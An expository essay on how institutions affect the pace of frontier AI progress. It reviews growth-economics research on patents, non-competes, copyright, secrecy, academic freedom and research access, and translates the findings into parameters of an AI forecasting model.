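Many growth economists disliked Jones's conclusion because it left policy with no power over long-run growth. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, defended a rival theory, called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In this theory, a larger population invents more kinds of product, which spreads research effort over more projects. Growth then depends on the share of its resources a society puts into research, not on the number of researchers, so policies, regulations and institutions that affect this share can permanently change the growth rate.

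Their evidence was that the number of researchers in the G5 (five large rich economies) grew less than a third as fast at the end of the twentieth century as in the early 1950s, yet American productivity growth did not fall dramatically. In their theory, steady growth requires a stable share of output spent on research and development, and the US share stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent from 1957 to 2000.

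Productivity growth slowed from around 2003, which fits Jones's theory better, though one slowdown can have many causes. Studies of single technologies are stronger evidence against the Schumpeterian view. Jones reports work with Nicholas Bloom and others on chips, crops, medicine and individual companies, which found that improvements were getting harder to find in almost every case. If research effort had merely been spreading over more products, effort on any one product should have stayed as effective. The argument has continued, and Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed tests of the two theories with new data from 19 rich countries.

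Jones's version looks like the safer default for AI, because the leading companies concentrate on a few general-purpose models and so have little of the product variety that the Schumpeterian argument relies on. But nobody has measured β well for frontier AI, so a forecaster who treats institutions as a level effect should at least try values of β near zero, where the two theories' predictions are much the same over ten years.

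### Creative destruction

Romer's model has another gap, which Romer acknowledged: new products never make old ones obsolete. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt built obsolescence into growth theory in *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992). In their model, companies compete to invent a better version of a product. The winner earns a monopoly profit until someone else invents a still better version and takes the market. The value of winning is roughly

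V = π / (r + z)

where π is the yearly profit, r is the interest rate and z is the chance each year that a rival makes the product obsolete. A product that earns $1 billion a year is worth $2 billion if the interest rate is 10 per cent and the yearly risk of replacement is 40 per cent. If the risk falls to 15 per cent, the product is worth $4 billion.

Companies decide how much research to fund based on V, so laws affect the frontier well before anyone breaks or enforces them. Weak protection against copying lowers the expected π, and fear of expropriation raises r. In the idea production function, these changes mainly reduce L and C, because a company that expects less profit hires fewer researchers and buys fewer chips. They change θ only if they also affect how productive the remaining researchers are.

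The same formula gives a successful company a reason to obstruct the next inventor. If its current product earns $1 billion a year and a better one would earn $1.2 billion, a newcomer would gain $1.2 billion a year from the better product, but the incumbent would gain only an extra $200 million. In Aghion and Howitt's basic model, incumbents therefore leave research to outsiders. But incumbents can raise the value of what they already own by reducing z, for example by lobbying for licences that newcomers struggle to get. A rule that protects profits therefore encourages research before a company has won its market but may encourage obstruction afterwards, so stronger protection doesn't always make the frontier advance faster.

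### Institutions as one of four variables

In *The New Kaldor Facts*, Jones and Romer (2010) set out what they thought growth theory should now explain. Nicholas Kaldor had listed six regularities of economic growth in 1961, which economists then explained mostly by the accumulation of physical capital. Jones and Romer instead focused on ideas, institutions, population and human capital (people's education and skills).

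They wanted models to explain ideas, population and human capital, but recommended treating institutions as older models had treated technology, as an important exogenous input. This is a useful precedent for AI forecasters, who can include a θ in the model and specify its path without waiting for a theory of politics.

Jones and Romer also showed how hard such a term is to measure. In their simplest equation, y = m · L^γ, income per person depends on the number of people who share ideas, L, and on a multiplier m that includes institutions and education. It is hard to estimate γ by comparing the growth of y with the growth of L, because m was changing over the same years. Estimates of γ from 1/4 to 2 all seemed defensible to them. On that range, if China's development doubled the number of researchers in the world, income elsewhere could rise by a factor of anywhere from 1.2 to 4. The same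 problem affects estimates of β in AI, because part of what looks like ideas getting harder to find could be θ getting worse.

Most of Jones and Romer's evidence on institutions concerns the adoption of existing ideas. Incomes in the poorest countries were about one-fiftieth of the US level, and differences in measured inputs such as capital and schooling explained less than half of the gap between countries. Growth rates also varied far more among poor countries than among rich ones. Jones and Romer reported very broad agreement that institutions must be the fundamental source of these differences. Their contribution was to stress that bad institutions can keep out ideas as well as waste workers and machines. Until 1996, for example, opponents of Wal-Mart used local permits to keep its stores out of Vermont. This also kept out its methods, including cross-docking (moving goods through a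 warehouse with little storage), which shops in Japan and South Korea could use at the time.

Only one of their cases concerns the frontier. Around 1300 China was the most technologically advanced country and had a large, integrated population, which in their model should have kept it ahead indefinitely. They concluded that only a remarkable and persistent failure of institutions could explain why it fell so far behind Europe. This argument by elimination is only as good as the model that predicted a permanent lead. The rest of their evidence is about catching up, so it is a poor guide to θ.

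### Distance to the frontier

A country may also need different rules for catching up than for leading. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Fabrizio Zilibotti argued this in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (2006). In their model, a firm can improve by copying the world's best technology or by inventing something new. A country far behind has a lot to copy, and does well with large investments by established firms and long-serving managers, even if this protects some mediocre ones. As the country catches up, it has less to copy and invention matters more. It then does better if it replaces weak managers and lets new firms challenge old ones.

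The change is politically difficult because the firms that grew rich under the old arrangement have the money to defend it. A country that keeps its catch-up institutions too long can stop converging before it reaches the frontier. Decades of fast growth are therefore weak evidence that a country's rules will suit frontier research, and a poor score on ordinary measures of competition is less useful to a forecaster when a country is copying technology than when it is inventing it.

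### Leaders and followers

*Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) models countries that choose their institutions knowing that ideas will cross borders. Each government faces a trade-off. If success pays much better than failure, entrepreneurs work harder and invent more, but incomes are unequal. The paper calls this arrangement "cutthroat" capitalism and the more equal alternative "cuddly" capitalism.

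A country's technology grows when its entrepreneurs succeed, and each success adds more technology the further the country is behind the frontier. If a follower's entrepreneurs succeed less often, it initially falls further behind, but the greater distance makes each success add more, until the follower grows as fast as the leader at a fixed distance behind it. A follower's institutions therefore affect the level of its technology but not its long-run growth rate. The leader has nobody ahead to learn from, so its institutions determine how fast the frontier moves, and therefore how fast every other country grows in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the frontier is the technology of the most advanced country, long-run world growth depends only on that country's rewards for innovation.

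Their evidence comes from the drug industry. The United States allows higher drug prices than other rich countries, and in 2006 American drug companies spent 21.8 per cent of sales on research, against 10.4 per cent in Germany and 8.7 per cent in France. But British companies spent 23.1 per cent, although Britain controls prices too, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that the figures vary a lot from year to year. European companies also sell a great deal in America, so American prices reward their research as well. The rules of its largest market may matter more to an innovating company than those of its home country. The theory is also weaker because, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, people produce many important innovations without large financial rewards, and more equal pay can sometimes encourage innovation.

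In most technologies, the frontier draws on several countries, not only the leader. According to Jones and Romer, American residents and companies received 82 per cent of US patents in the early 1960s but about half by the 2000s. Acemoglu and colleagues examine a version of their model in which the frontier is an average of all countries' technology, weighted towards the most advanced. Their main result holds if the weighting is steep enough, but fails if every country counts equally.

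A few companies in the United States and China train the most capable AI systems, so the institutions of one or both of those countries probably matter most for forecasting frontier AI.

A strong runner-up limits how much the leader's institutions can matter. If research conditions in the leading country collapsed, the frontier would stall only until the second country caught up. Acemoglu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the same country always stays ahead, which simplifies the mathematics but is doubtful over a decade of AI. Catching up would also take longer than the gap between the two countries suggests. In their equation, followers progress partly by drawing on the leader's ideas, so the runner-up slows down when the leader does.

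Dependence on so few countries also makes the frontier harder to predict. If a hundred countries contributed equally, the effects of good and bad laws would roughly cancel out, and a forecaster could reasonably hold institutions constant. With only two countries, nothing would offset a decision made in Washington or Beijing.

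## Property rights: patents, trade secrets, labour contracts and copyright

Property rights can speed up or slow down progress at the frontier. For the reasons North and Romer gave, secure rights attract investment in research, which brings more researchers and compute into a field. But most inventions improve on earlier ones, and a right that rewards the first inventor can stop later inventors from making such improvements, which economists call follow-on innovation.

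The two inventors could agree on a licence, since both gain if the improvement gets made. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, use a simple model to show why they might not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement costs $6 million to develop and is worth either $10 million or $7 million. The developer knows which, but the owner of the original patent doesn't. The developer would pay a $1 million fee in either case, but a $4 million fee only if the improvement is worth $10 million. If the owner thinks the chance of the higher value is more than one in four, asking for $4 million earns more on average. An improvement worth $7 million then doesn't get made, even though it would cost only $6 million to develop.

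The same model also contains an argument for patents. If nobody owns the original idea, two developers may each hold back from building on it for fear that the other will enter too and both will lose money. A patent owner can remove that risk by licensing only one of them. Whether stronger rights help or hurt is therefore an empirical question.

### French law in German counties

Some of the best evidence on broad legal reform comes from a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions in some places but not in comparable ones. In *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation*, Donges, Meier and Silva (2021) studied the French occupation of parts of Germany after the Revolution of 1789. French armies held the land west of the Rhine by 1795, took much of the north and west over the next fifteen years, and withdrew in 1813. The French abolished the guilds, which had controlled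 who could practise a trade, and loosened trade licences. They introduced the Code civil, which treated citizens equally before the law and protected private property more strongly. They also ended serfdom and began to transfer land from lords to peasants. Many unoccupied states made similar reforms much later.

Donges and colleagues scored 881 counties by the average number of years since the four reforms. The Rhineland, which the French ruled for 19 years, scored about 100 in 1900. The researchers then counted patents per million people in 1890, 1900 and 1910, including only patents that owners had renewed for at least ten years. The renewal fee rose each year, so owners kept paying only for valuable inventions.

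Prosperous places may adopt better laws, so the researchers used only the differences in scores that the length of French rule could predict. This method works if the French chose territory for reasons unrelated to its inventive potential. Rivers, coal, large towns and similar features explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the length of occupation. Adding the distance to Paris explained about 20 percentage points more, as one would expect if France wanted a military buffer. Prussia's preferences after Napoleon's defeat are also consistent with the French not having picked the most promising territory. Prussia asked for Saxony, which people at the time considered one of the most promising regions, but had to accept the Rhineland and Westphalia, which later produced more patents per head than Saxony.

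Counties with 19 years of French rule had more than twice as many patents per head as unoccupied ones. The estimated gap equals 122 per cent of the average county's rate, or 93 per cent with controls for coal mining and for employment in industry and services. It was 264 per cent in chemicals and electrical engineering, the high technology of the time, and 80 per cent in everything else. Occupied counties also sent more products to world's fairs, so the gap doesn't only reflect a greater tendency to patent inventions.

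Regions that adopted one reform early usually adopted all four early, so Donges and colleagues could compare the reforms only indirectly. They found the effect in regions with specialised trade courts but not in regions without them. It was strong in cities and too weak to detect reliably in the countryside, where the end of serfdom and the land reform should have mattered most. It was much larger for patents held by firms (189 per cent) than for those held by individuals (57 per cent). Donges and colleagues concluded that the Code civil and the abolition of guilds mattered more than the other two reforms. This evidence is only suggestive, because cities differ from villages in many ways besides their laws.

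The two reforms that seem to have mattered most opened trades to newcomers and made business law more reliable. Neither strengthened patents, and a single patent law covered all of Germany from 1877. In a summary for VoxEU, Donges, Meier and Silva suggest that removing modern barriers to entry, such as occupational licensing, could encourage innovation even in developed countries.

A forecaster should be careful about applying the size of this effect to AI. The study compares counties, so it can't show how much more Germany as a whole invented. If the gap between counties opened evenly between 1815 and 1900, it widened by only about 1 per cent a year, which would be too little to notice in a five-year forecast of AI. The gap also shrank from 212 per cent in 1890 to 95 per cent in 1910, as the rest of Germany came under similar laws, so the laws seem to have raised the level of invention without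 permanently raising its growth rate.

### Invention without patents

Countries without patent laws have invented a great deal, even though patents are the property right that governments design specifically for inventors. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, classified 32,952 exhibits from the world's fairs of 1851 in London and 1876 in Philadelphia. Exhibits are a useful measure of innovation because products didn't need a patent to be shown. Switzerland, which had no patent law, had the second-highest number of exhibits per head at the London fair. Countries without patent laws also won more than their share of medals.

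Patent laws seem to have changed what people invented. At the Great Exhibition of 1851, a quarter of the exhibits from countries without patents were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing rose from 11 to 37 per cent of its exhibits. Inventors in both industries could keep their methods secret, but a rival could buy a manufacturing machine and take it apart. So exhibitors had patented only about 10 per cent of scientific instruments, compared with nearly 40 per cent of manufacturing machines. Moser (2012) later found that 89 per cent of British exhibits in 1851 had no patent.

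Moser compares a handful of countries that differed in many other ways, and the three without patents were small and could borrow inventions from larger neighbours. A forced change of law within one country gives a cleaner comparison. In 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover and several smaller states and immediately imposed its own patent system, which rejected about nine applications in ten. In *The Consequences of Radical Patent-Regime Change*, Donges and Selgert (2021) found that patents per head in the annexed districts fell by about 56 per cent compared with the rest of Prussia.

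Over the same period, however, the annexed districts' exhibits at world's fairs rose from 39.5 per million people in 1862 to 124.8 in 1873, while those of the old Prussian districts rose from 58.4 to 110.6. Donges and Selgert suggest that fewer patents on machines and processes let other firms use the best production methods. Exhibits fell in technologies where the stock of patents grew, which supports this explanation. Their main estimate, a 320 per cent increase by 1873, is probably too large, because the raw figures imply a relative rise of about two-thirds. They also had data from only one fair before the annexation, so they couldn't check whether the districts were already following different trends.

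### Rights that block the next inventor

The sequencing of the human genome gave economists a way to measure how ownership affects follow-on research. Celera, a private company, published an incomplete draft in 2001. The publicly funded Human Genome Project made its results public and was due to finish in 2003. Celera protected its data on each gene by contract until the public project sequenced that gene. Anyone could look at the data, but companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on it.

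*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's 1,682 genes with others sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3 per cent had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 per cent. Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with, so Williams also compared the same genes before and after protection ended, and checked whether genes that Celera held for longer did worse. She estimated that the protection reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 per cent, although it lasted two years at most.

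Celera might never have joined the race to sequence the human genome if it had not expected to sell its data. After it joined, the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. Williams measured how much Celera's intellectual property protection reduced later research and product development, but not the value of getting the genome sooner.

Patents on genes seem to have done much less harm. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams 2015) compared 4,858 genes in successful US patent applications with 10,672 genes in unsuccessful ones. The two groups attracted similar interest both before and after the applications. The data rule out a change of more than about 2 per cent in scientific publications or clinical trials, but not a 17 per cent drop in diagnostic tests. A second method, based on differences in leniency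 between patent examiners, also found no effect. Sampat and Williams point out that Celera turned to contracts after the patent office had largely rejected its applications. A country that weakens its patents may therefore get contracts and secrecy instead of free access.

Patents have caused more trouble in other fields. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, randomly assigns three judges to each case, and some judges are more inclined than others to strike patents down. Galasso and Schankerman used this random assignment to compare patents that survived with patents that didn't. An earlier version of their study covered 1,357 decisions on 1,258 patents from 1983 to 2008, according to Written Description (2013), a patent-law blog. Striking down a patent raised later citations to it by about 50 per cent. The increase began only after two years, which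 suggests that it came from new inventions rather than publicity from the case.

"Patents and Cumulative Innovation" (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) found that after courts invalidated a patent, later patents cited it more often in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The increase came entirely from small companies building on patents owned by large ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, because an inventor can cite a patent without needing a licence for it. The study also covers only patents that courts removed after the invention existed, so it doesn't show what would have happened if inventors had never expected a patent.

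### Contracts that stop people leaving

Companies can also protect their knowledge with non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining or founding a rival for some time after they leave. Employers argue that they would spend less on research if staff could take the results to a competitor.

American states differ in how strictly they enforce noncompete agreements, and some have changed their rules. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examines every such change between 1991 and 2014. States that made the agreements easier to enforce by an average amount had 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents, weighted by citations. *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) estimates a fall of 13 per cent, with larger losses among the most novel patents. An article on ProMarket reports that corporate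 patents fell gradually, by about 14 per cent within five years, and that the fall persisted.

Johnson and colleagues found that when non-competes were stricter, companies invested more in research, as employers had argued, but inventors changed jobs less. Companies raised L and C and still produced fewer inventions, so in the idea production function, research productivity θ must have fallen by more than patents did. A forecaster who looked only at research budgets would have predicted faster progress.

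### Secrecy and staff in AI companies

AI companies protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret, as Moser's findings would suggest. A chatbot's answers reveal little about how its developer trained it, so rivals can't easily copy the method from the product. Software patents are also vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States, where the Supreme Court struck down software patent claims in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* in 2014. Google has held a US patent on the Transformer since 2019, but its competitors have built their main products on that design.

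A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The law forbids stealing it or disclosing it in breach of contract, but lets rivals discover it independently. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no expiry date, and its owner never has to publish it. Trade-secret law therefore raises L and C by protecting the profits from research, but lowers θ for the industry because several companies use researchers and compute to find the same method. Celera's case is closer to trade secrecy than gene patents are, though Celera let everyone look at its data. Companies also choose to publish less than the law allows, which is a matter of research norms.

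Companies lose some of their secrecy when staff change jobs. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, where courts refuse to enforce non-competes. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI in 2021, and no contract could have stopped them from starting a competitor. They could not lawfully take confidential documents, but people who have spent years training large models know which approaches failed. Companies elsewhere have more control, since English courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable.

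If California began to enforce non-competes and θ fell by 15 per cent, in line with the estimates for patents, effective compute would eventually run one to two months behind the forecast at METR's growth rates up to 2029. A fall of 25 per cent, the middle of Williams's range for Celera, would put it two to three months behind. Neither figure includes any effect on AI systems that do research themselves. These estimates are rough because they apply findings about patents and genes to software, but they suggest that rules on secrets and staff matter less to a forecast of the AI frontier than the technical parameters do.

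Today's forecasts already include the effect of California's rules, so a forecaster would need to adjust θ only if those rules changed or if companies in a place with different rules took the lead. A nationwide ban on non-competes, which the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2024 and a court blocked before it took effect, would have made little difference to companies in California.

### Copyright on training data

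Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. In the United States they can use it without permission if the use is "fair", which courts decide case by case. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

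Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge of the same court, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors who sued had presented too little evidence that Meta's models would harm sales of their books. But he wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Neither ruling binds other judges.

Other countries have written copyright exceptions into their statutes. Since 2019 Japan has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. An EU directive from the same year lets research organisations mine any text they can lawfully access. Companies may too, unless the owner has opted out.

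Copyright could affect an AI forecast through money or data. Payments to copyright owners would lower C by leaving less money for chips, but the Anthropic settlement was less than 1 per cent of the $200 billion a year that *GATE* uses as its starting value for world spending on compute. Losing data would be more serious. A rule that removed a large body of text would lower S at once and later lower θ by making further improvements harder. Negotiating with millions of owners would also create the kind of bargaining failure that Galasso and Schankerman describe. Developers could replace some of the lost text with licensed or machine-generated text, so the net loss is hard to estimate.

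Japan's permissive copyright rule hasn't made it a leader in frontier AI. One country is weak evidence, but it suggests that copyright has been a smaller constraint than the supply of money, chips and experienced staff.

### The security of data centres

Large data centres depend on basic property rights. C falls when investors fear that a government will seize the building or tax away its earnings, or that customers will break long contracts.

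The formula from Aghion and Howitt's model, V = π / (r + z), gives a rough idea of how much such fears matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of AI chips earns $1 billion in its first year (π), investors require a 10 per cent return (r), and newer chips reduce the earnings by 20 per cent a year (z). The chips are then worth about $3.3 billion. If investors also fear a 5 per cent yearly chance of losing everything, r rises to 15 per cent and the value falls by 14 per cent, to about $2.9 billion. For a power station whose earnings shrink by only 3 per cent a year, the same fear would cut the value by 28 per cent. Chips pay back quickly, so they are less exposed to distant political risks than the power stations that supply them.

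Insecure contracts could still cause larger errors in an AI forecast than bad patent law, because they can slow the growth of compute for years. If compute doubled each year instead of growing 2.6-fold, the forecast of compute would be 2.2 times too high after three years. That shortfall alone equals about four months of progress at METR's growth rates, not counting the slower growth of S. The German evidence fits this concern, as the effect of legal reform was largest, at 329 per cent, for high-tech patents held by firms, in industries that needed expensive laboratories.

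### Why one score can mislead

An index of property rights usually gives a higher score for stronger protection. Several changes that would raise such a score push the terms of an AI forecast in different directions:

| Stronger right | Researchers (L) and compute (C) | Research productivity (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contracts and safety from seizure | Rise | Little change |
| Broad patents on AI methods | Rise for the patent owners | Falls if small companies need licences from large ones |
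| Stricter trade-secret law | Rise | Falls, because companies repeat each other's work |
| Enforceable non-competes | Rise | Falls |
| Copyright that requires permission for training | C falls slightly | Falls if developers lose data |

In Germany, French reforms that made business law more reliable raised invention, and so, apparently, did a Prussian patent office that refused most applicants. A forecaster who used a single score for property rights would probably count the reforms as an improvement and the refusals as a deterioration.

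A reform can also have opposing effects that lower effective compute at first and raise it later. Suppose a government strengthens all business contracts, including non-competes, and more secure investment raises compute growth from 2.6-fold to 2.7-fold a year while θ falls by 15 per cent. With values from the middle of METR's ranges, effective compute would be lower than forecast for about three and a half years and higher after that. The reform would delay a milestone forecast for 2028 but bring forward one forecast for the 2030s.

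## Research freedom: who chooses the questions and who sees the results

Governments, funders, universities and employers also set rules about which questions researchers may study, whose results they can use and what they may publish. In the idea production function, these rules mainly affect research productivity, θ.

The freedom to choose a question affects how many ideas get tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten teams are looking for a better training method and that each plausible approach has a one in ten chance of working. If a manager puts all ten teams on one approach, the chance of success is 10 per cent. If each team tries a different approach, it is about 65 per cent, for the same money. *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) reports that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, made a similar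 argument after the war, quoting the physicist Enrico Fermi's view that scientists need individual freedom "to insure that no important line of attack is neglected". The calculation assumes that one team is enough to test an approach. If an approach needs hundreds of people and most of the available compute, ten small teams may all fail.

The freedom to use other people's results and materials saves repeated work. If four companies each spend 100 researcher-years finding the same method, the industry has wasted 300 researcher-years. This freedom also lets people with different interests apply a discovery in ways its inventor never considered. Both benefits depend on the freedom to publish, but publication isn't always enough, because licences can still restrict use, as Celera's did.

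### Room to fail

Funders limit the choice of questions when they pay only for projects that look certain to work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, typically funds a specific project for three to five years and is reluctant to renew one that has produced little. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews their appointments at least once, and lets them change direction.

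*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in the mid-1990s with NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. The second group was weighted to match the first group's earlier publication record. The institute's scientists published 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

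The institute chose its scientists for their promise, so it may have picked people who were about to succeed anyway. Matching on past publications reduces this problem but can't remove it. The appointments also came with generous funding and careful feedback, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the effect of tolerating failure. Part of the 39 per cent may therefore come from the funding, which belongs in L and C, and the effect on θ is probably smaller than 39 per cent.

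### Department heads in Chinese universities

Chinese universities give their leaders more control over research than most Western ones do. According to *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024), the authorities appoint department chairs and deans centrally, and since 2013 every department has been required to have a leader appointed by the Communist Party.

In *Power and the Direction of Research*, Daron Acemoglu, David Yang and Jie Zhou found that when a new leader took over at leading Chinese universities, staff began to write papers closer to the leader's own research. The timing, compared with departments whose leader did not change, suggests that the new leader caused the change. However, a university might appoint someone because it already wants to move into that person's field, in which case the leader is carrying out a decision that others made.

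The shift narrows the range of ideas, but its effect on θ depends on the leader's judgement. A department that follows an excellent scientist into a promising field may discover more than it otherwise would. The larger danger is that many departments follow the same official priorities, leaving nobody to try the approaches those priorities overlook.

### Easier access to engineered mice

The best evidence on the use of other people's materials comes from mouse genetics. Laboratories engineer mice to develop particular diseases or to lack particular genes. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of these mice, Cre-lox mice and Onco mice, and set strict conditions on academic use, including claims on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH negotiated agreements that gave academics free licences and let a non-profit laboratory distribute the mice.

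Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked annual citations up to 2006 for 2,223 articles that had introduced new mice to science. About a tenth of the articles concerned mice that the agreements covered. Citations to these articles rose by 21 per cent relative to those on similar mice that the agreements didn't affect. The gain was 15 per cent up to 2003 and 32 per cent in the following three years, as researchers had time to build on each other's work.

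Most of the increase came from new kinds of research. Citations from papers with keywords that had never appeared in research on that mouse rose by 25 per cent, while citations from papers with only familiar keywords did not rise detectably. For Cre-lox mice, citations by senior scientists who had not used the mouse before rose by 25 per cent, while citations by previous users did not rise.

The two agreements had different effects because they lifted different restrictions. Academics had struggled to get Cre-lox mice, and after the agreement opened access, citations in basic research journals rose by 78 per cent while those in applied journals fell by 21 per cent. Onco mice had been available, but anyone who found a commercial use risked a legal claim. The agreement removed that risk, and citations rose by 56 per cent in applied journals but not in basic ones.

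DuPont and the NIH negotiated in private, and scientists had been asking for access since the early 1990s, so the timing was probably unrelated to any sudden surge of interest in these mice. The evidence is weaker for Onco mice, because citations to them had started to rise before the agreement. The samples are also small, with 52 Cre-lox mice and 160 Onco mice.

Easier access could still have slowed progress if it had discouraged people from creating new mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no decline in the creation of new mice. That result may not carry over to AI companies, because universities and public grants paid for much of the work on mice, whereas an AI company has to recover the cost of its research from customers.

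### The scientific boycott after 1914

The First World War was a more extreme test. Before 1914, scientists across Europe and North America read each other's journals. Germans had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The war delayed foreign journals and ended most international conferences. Afterwards, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its partners, which kept the division going well into the 1920s.

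Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018) that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent after the First World War began. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the newer work and were not simply refusing to cite it.

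Iaria and his co-authors then compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on research from their own country. After 1914 the output of American biochemists, who had depended on research from the enemy side, fell by about 30 per cent relative to that of American biologists, who had depended mostly on American research. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated research and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

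The war itself could have caused the difference, so the researchers collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at a higher rate. The difference remained when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they compared only scientists in the same field and on the same side of the war. These checks make the causal claim convincing. But the study measures one group's loss relative to another's, and some research may have moved from biochemistry into other fields, so world science probably lost less than 30 per cent.

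The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. An AI company that publishes a hundred routine papers but keeps its one important method secret may therefore slow the field almost as much as a company that publishes nothing.

The split also made paper titles on the two sides less alike. If isolated scientists had mainly repeated each other's work, their titles should have stayed similar. In this case, losing good ideas to build on seems to have done more harm than duplication, though titles are a crude measure of what scientists study.

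If θ fell by 30 per cent in AI and stayed there, effective compute would eventually run about three months behind the forecast, assuming METR's growth rates up to 2029. Across METR's range for β, the delay is between two and a half and four months. This leaves out the effect on AI systems that do research themselves.

### Academic freedom scores

Audretsch and colleagues studied whether general conditions in a country matter, which a forecaster can't learn from studies of single events. They used the Academic Freedom Index, which combines the judgements of more than 2,000 experts into a score from 0 to 1 for each country and year. Across 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, a rise of one standard deviation, roughly 0.3 points, was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later and 29 per cent more citations to patents after five years.

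The study compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences such as geography, but not of other things that changed at the same time. Germany's score collapsed when the Nazis took power, but the Nazis also drove out many of the country's best scientists. South Korea's score rose in the same decades that it increased research spending from under 1 per cent of national income to about 4 per cent. Controlling for income per head, population and migration reduces the 41 per cent figure to 32 per cent, but the study doesn't control for research spending.

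To better isolate the causal effect, the researchers used only the variation in academic freedom that a country's earlier level of democracy could predict. This works if democracy affects patents only through academic freedom, which is hard to believe, and they acknowledge that the evidence on this point conflicts. The estimated gain in citations rises from 29 per cent to more than 200 per cent with this method, which suggests that it also picks up other benefits of democracy.

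The timing of the patent results is also odd. Greater freedom should take years to produce more patents, since researchers have to do the work first. Yet the association with patents is almost the same in the same year (40 per cent) as four years later (39 per cent), which suggests that a third factor may be driving both freedom and patents. The citation results look more plausible because that association grows over time.

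The differences between countries are more relevant to the frontier. The association was 115 per cent among the 25 countries with the most patents, but slightly negative outside the top 75. Countries that mostly copy technology may have less use for free universities, as distance-to-frontier theory predicts. But the top 25 also include countries such as Germany, where freedom collapsed along with much else, so its effect is hard to isolate.

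Between 2011 and 2021 the score fell by 0.15 in the United States and by 0.12 in China. Taken literally, the study's main estimate implies that these declines reduced patents by about 15 and 12 per cent respectively. Yet applications to China's patent office roughly tripled over those years. Chinese subsidies encouraged many low-quality patents, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows how easily money and policy can outweigh the effect of freedom. In their 2023 version, Audretsch and colleagues estimated that the worldwide decline had reduced patents by at least 4 per cent. A 4 per cent fall in θ would put effective compute less than two weeks behind a forecast.

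### AI companies publish less

AI companies used to publish most of their important research, including Google's 2017 paper on the Transformer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture, data and training methods in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. But OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and compute, citing competition and safety. Fist and colleagues describe current disclosure as minimal and say that much of the best information stays inside companies.

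The change follows from Romer's theory. A company that publishes a method raises θ for the whole industry but lowers its own expected profit. When chatbots brought in little money, companies gained more from attracting researchers who wanted to publish than from keeping their methods secret. Once the products were worth billions, secrecy became more valuable.

One recent episode gives a rough idea of the delay and repeated work that secrecy causes. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but didn't publish the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, along with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a paper that let every company read how it was trained. DeepSeek had to repeat some of OpenAI's work, though knowing that the approach could succeed helped.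 Methods also spread when staff change employers, which California's courts make easy.

Secrecy therefore seems to delay rivals by months, at least for ideas that a successful product reveals. Fist and his co-authors think that most or all leading companies in the United States and China already understand the basic relationships between compute, data and capability. If they are right, θ has fallen less at the frontier than the studies of mice and the war suggest.

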